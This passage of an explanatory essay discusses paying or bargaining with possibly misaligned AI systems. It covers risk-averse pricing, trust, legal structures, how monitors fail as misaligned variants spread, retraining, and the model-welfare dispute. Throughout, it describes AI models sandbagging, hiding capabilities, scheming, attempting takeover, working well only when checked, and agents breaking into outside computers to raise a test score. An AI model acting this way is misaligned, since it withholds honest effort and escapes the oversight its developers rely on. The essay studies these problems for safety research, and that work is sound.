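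Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out how much one might have to pay. It proposes training AI systems to value extra money less and less as they get more of it. In its main example, the utility of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

By this formula, $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and no fortune is worth more than 1. Now suppose a misaligned AI, one with goals its developer didn't intend, has a 50 percent chance of taking over the world. Doing a piece of safety research well would cut that chance to 49 percent, so it is tempted to sandbag. If a payment of x matters to it only when the takeover fails, it does the work properly when

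0.49 + 0.51·u(x) ≥ 0.50

That requires u(x) to be at least 0.0196, which a payment of $1.99 achieves. An AI that valued every dollar equally would require almost 2 percent of the universe for the same job.

Deterring the takeover attempt itself requires a larger payment, about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, if the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep their word. For research that nobody can judge yet, Forethought suggests waiting to pay until people can judge it. A five-year wait would raise the payment to about $633.

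These prices follow from the assumed utility formula, so they are weak evidence of what a real system would accept. Changing the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the $394 price to $3.94 million. An AI that was certain its takeover would succeed would refuse any offer.

Another weakness of the proposal, which matters more for everyday work, is that an AI might stop trying once it had saved some money, if extra money means less and less to it. Forethought replies that developers could probably train it to work equally hard at any level of wealth. But similar training could probably also make a model work equally hard on tasks it likes and tasks it doesn't, which would make a wage unnecessary. Payment makes more sense where training doesn't work, as with an AI that is deliberately hiding what it can do.

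### Trust, memory and identity

An offer can motivate a model only if the model believes it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that models are easy to deceive because people control so much of what they see and remember. A model can't easily tell a real offer from the many fake ones in tests and prompts. It would help if developers reliably paid small sums and had a channel they never used for fake offers.

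A model negotiates at a disadvantage because it forgets the conversation, while the company permanently keeps what it learns, including any admission that the model has been sandbagging. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests placing a summary of the agreement at the start of later prompts, or training the model on documents about it. The second method is probably better in practice, but developers can also use it to teach a model false facts, and a capable model may know that.

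Another obstacle is legal. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own its wages or enforce a contract. Redwood Research proposes that the company donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. Once people had confirmed that the model kept its side of the bargain, it could spend some of the money on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge the rest of what the model had done.

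It is also unclear whom a company would be bargaining with, because it may run thousands of copies of one model at once. A single wage would be enough if each copy cares equally about what any copy receives, but each would need its own if it cares only about itself. Forethought recommends paying every copy, since at 10 cents a day this would still cost far less than the work is worth.

Later versions may not honor a bargain that an earlier one made. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population in which companies copy, modify and retire AI systems. An aligned variant gives a share x_a of its resources to people, and a misaligned variant keeps everything. Monitors catch the misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of what it has. The misaligned variant therefore spreads if

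σq < x_a

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, q falls as the share of misaligned variants, z, rises: q = q₀(1 − z). With x_a = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.8, the tipping point is z = 0.75. Misaligned variants die out if their share starts below that point and take over if it starts above. The same logic would apply to a variant that accepted its wages but skimped on the work, if developers kept copying whichever variant looked more productive.

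*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about bargaining with inconsistent systems. A model can be worth bargaining with even if it lacks a single coherent set of goals, as long as it behaves better when people make offers and responds to whether they follow through. Other barriers may matter more. A safety group may have no authority to offer what a model wants, and a developer could train its models to refuse outsiders' deals.

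The taxonomy favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, such as rewarding a model if it stops sandbagging on tasks that are easy to check. Ordinary training is also most likely to work on those tasks. Bargains are most needed for research that nobody can grade, where it is hardest to know whether the model has done what it agreed to do.

Promising today's models money did little to improve their accuracy, so they don't clearly pass even the minimal test. But a promise in a prompt is a weak incentive. A fairer experiment would give a model saved notes and a real budget, pay it for good work over many jobs, and compare its work with that of an unpaid copy with the same notes.

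### Changing the preference itself

A developer could retrain a model until it no longer avoids a task, instead of rewarding it for doing the task. This works only if the model's preference causes the low effort, and if training changes that preference and not just the model's choices in tests.

Suppose a model picks scientific titles over property listings 90 percent of the time, and scores 78 on the titles and 70 on equally hard listings. After retraining on choices, it picks each half of the time. If it now scores 77 on the listings, the retraining probably helped. If it still scores 70, its work on listings is no better, and the developer can no longer use its preference ranking to find the tasks it does poorly.

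Rewarding careful work on the listings and leaving the choices alone is safer. For a user who wants a sorted list, the problem was the poor effort, and what the model would rather have done doesn't matter much. The worry that the reward only hides a symptom is stronger for a model that withholds effort to protect some larger goal. Training could teach that model to work well only where it expects to be checked. Developers should therefore keep some disliked tasks out of the retraining and see whether the improvement carries over to them.

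Retraining can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. Forethought cites experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to deceive people and give malicious advice. The training may have taught the models what sort of character they were playing. A model trained to claim that it loves alphabetizing might become more diligent, or it might learn to say whatever its developer wants to hear.

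### Could rewards teach a model to slack?

A badly designed reward can encourage low effort. Suppose a developer pays a model a dollar for every point by which it beats its previous score. A model that can score 80 would earn 20 dollars by starting at 60 and then improving to 80, but could earn little if it scored 80 from the start. The developer can avoid this by paying for the score itself, measured against a standard that the model can't influence.

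Deals about sandbagging are harder to design because the developer is rewarding a model for ending bad behavior. Redwood Research warns that models that read about such deals in their training data may ask for one without ever having withheld anything. It tentatively suggests compensating only models that really were scheming, that is, secretly working toward their own goals. That stops the false claims but offers nothing to a model that was honest all along. Such a program would need some reward for honest models too, or the next generation could learn that scheming is rewarded.

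The risk also depends on how the model learns. A payment made after training ends can't reinforce anything unless the model remembers it. But if the developer later trains on records of these deals, the next model could learn the pattern of slacking and then getting paid. Small rewards may sometimes reduce effort in people too, though the evidence for a general rule is weak.

### The dispute over model welfare

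Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to the thinking behind some of these proposals. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) says that AI systems have no feelings or preferences of their own. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that describes the model's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman thinks a model trained this way will act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and may be impossible to control.

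He also considers the evidence circular, because the company teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life and people then take that uncertainty as a sign that it may have one. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports an interview in which he made a similar complaint about an instruction that Claude may act as a conscientious objector, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. He answered "No. Not while I'm around" when asked whether Microsoft would protect its models' feelings as Anthropic does.

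*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to the worry about self-fulfilling training. It reports that models can come to behave like the AI systems they read about, for good or ill. If so, stories about resentful AI workers could produce resentful models, and stories about AI systems that do dull work properly could help. This is a reason to be careful about what models read, including documents about deals.

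Suleyman's main example is weaker. He describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke into outside computers while trying to raise a test score, and asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that somebody was violating their rights. The incident shows that models can become hard to control without such a belief, but it doesn't show how much worse the belief would make them.

The circularity argument is a good objection to relying on a model's statements about its feelings, but it doesn't account for task preferences. Wang and colleagues found similar preferences in models from ten companies, including models that were never trained on Anthropic's constitution. Most ways of raising effort, such as better graders or contracts, also don't require telling a model that it has welfare. Salib and Goldstein base their case on human safety, and their definition of advanced AI explicitly leaves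 out consciousness.

The underlying disagreement is about where dangerous goals come from. Wages and rights could create the problem they are meant to solve if models acquire such goals mainly because people treat them as beings with interests. But if training models to achieve things produces these goals anyway, a model that gets nothing for cooperating has little to lose by resisting. Neither side can cite an experiment that compares otherwise identical models trained with and without talk of their welfare. Such an experiment is feasible, and it could measure effort on dull tasks as well as resistance to shutdown.

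AI models might have welfare, which is a separate reason to give them some choice or payment, whether or not they work harder. Nobody knows whether any current model can benefit from either. The argument for acting anyway is that some precautions require very little, such as an option to leave abusive conversations or the ban on needless cruelty toward its models that Anthropic announced in October 2026. Suleyman would reply that such measures could lead to an enormous loss of control.

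The welfare argument also counts against using what a model wants as an incentive. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that if a model's wants are real and extremely easy to meet, it may be wrong to make the model earn them. A developer who accepted this would meet those wants unconditionally, and would then have less to offer in exchange for effort.
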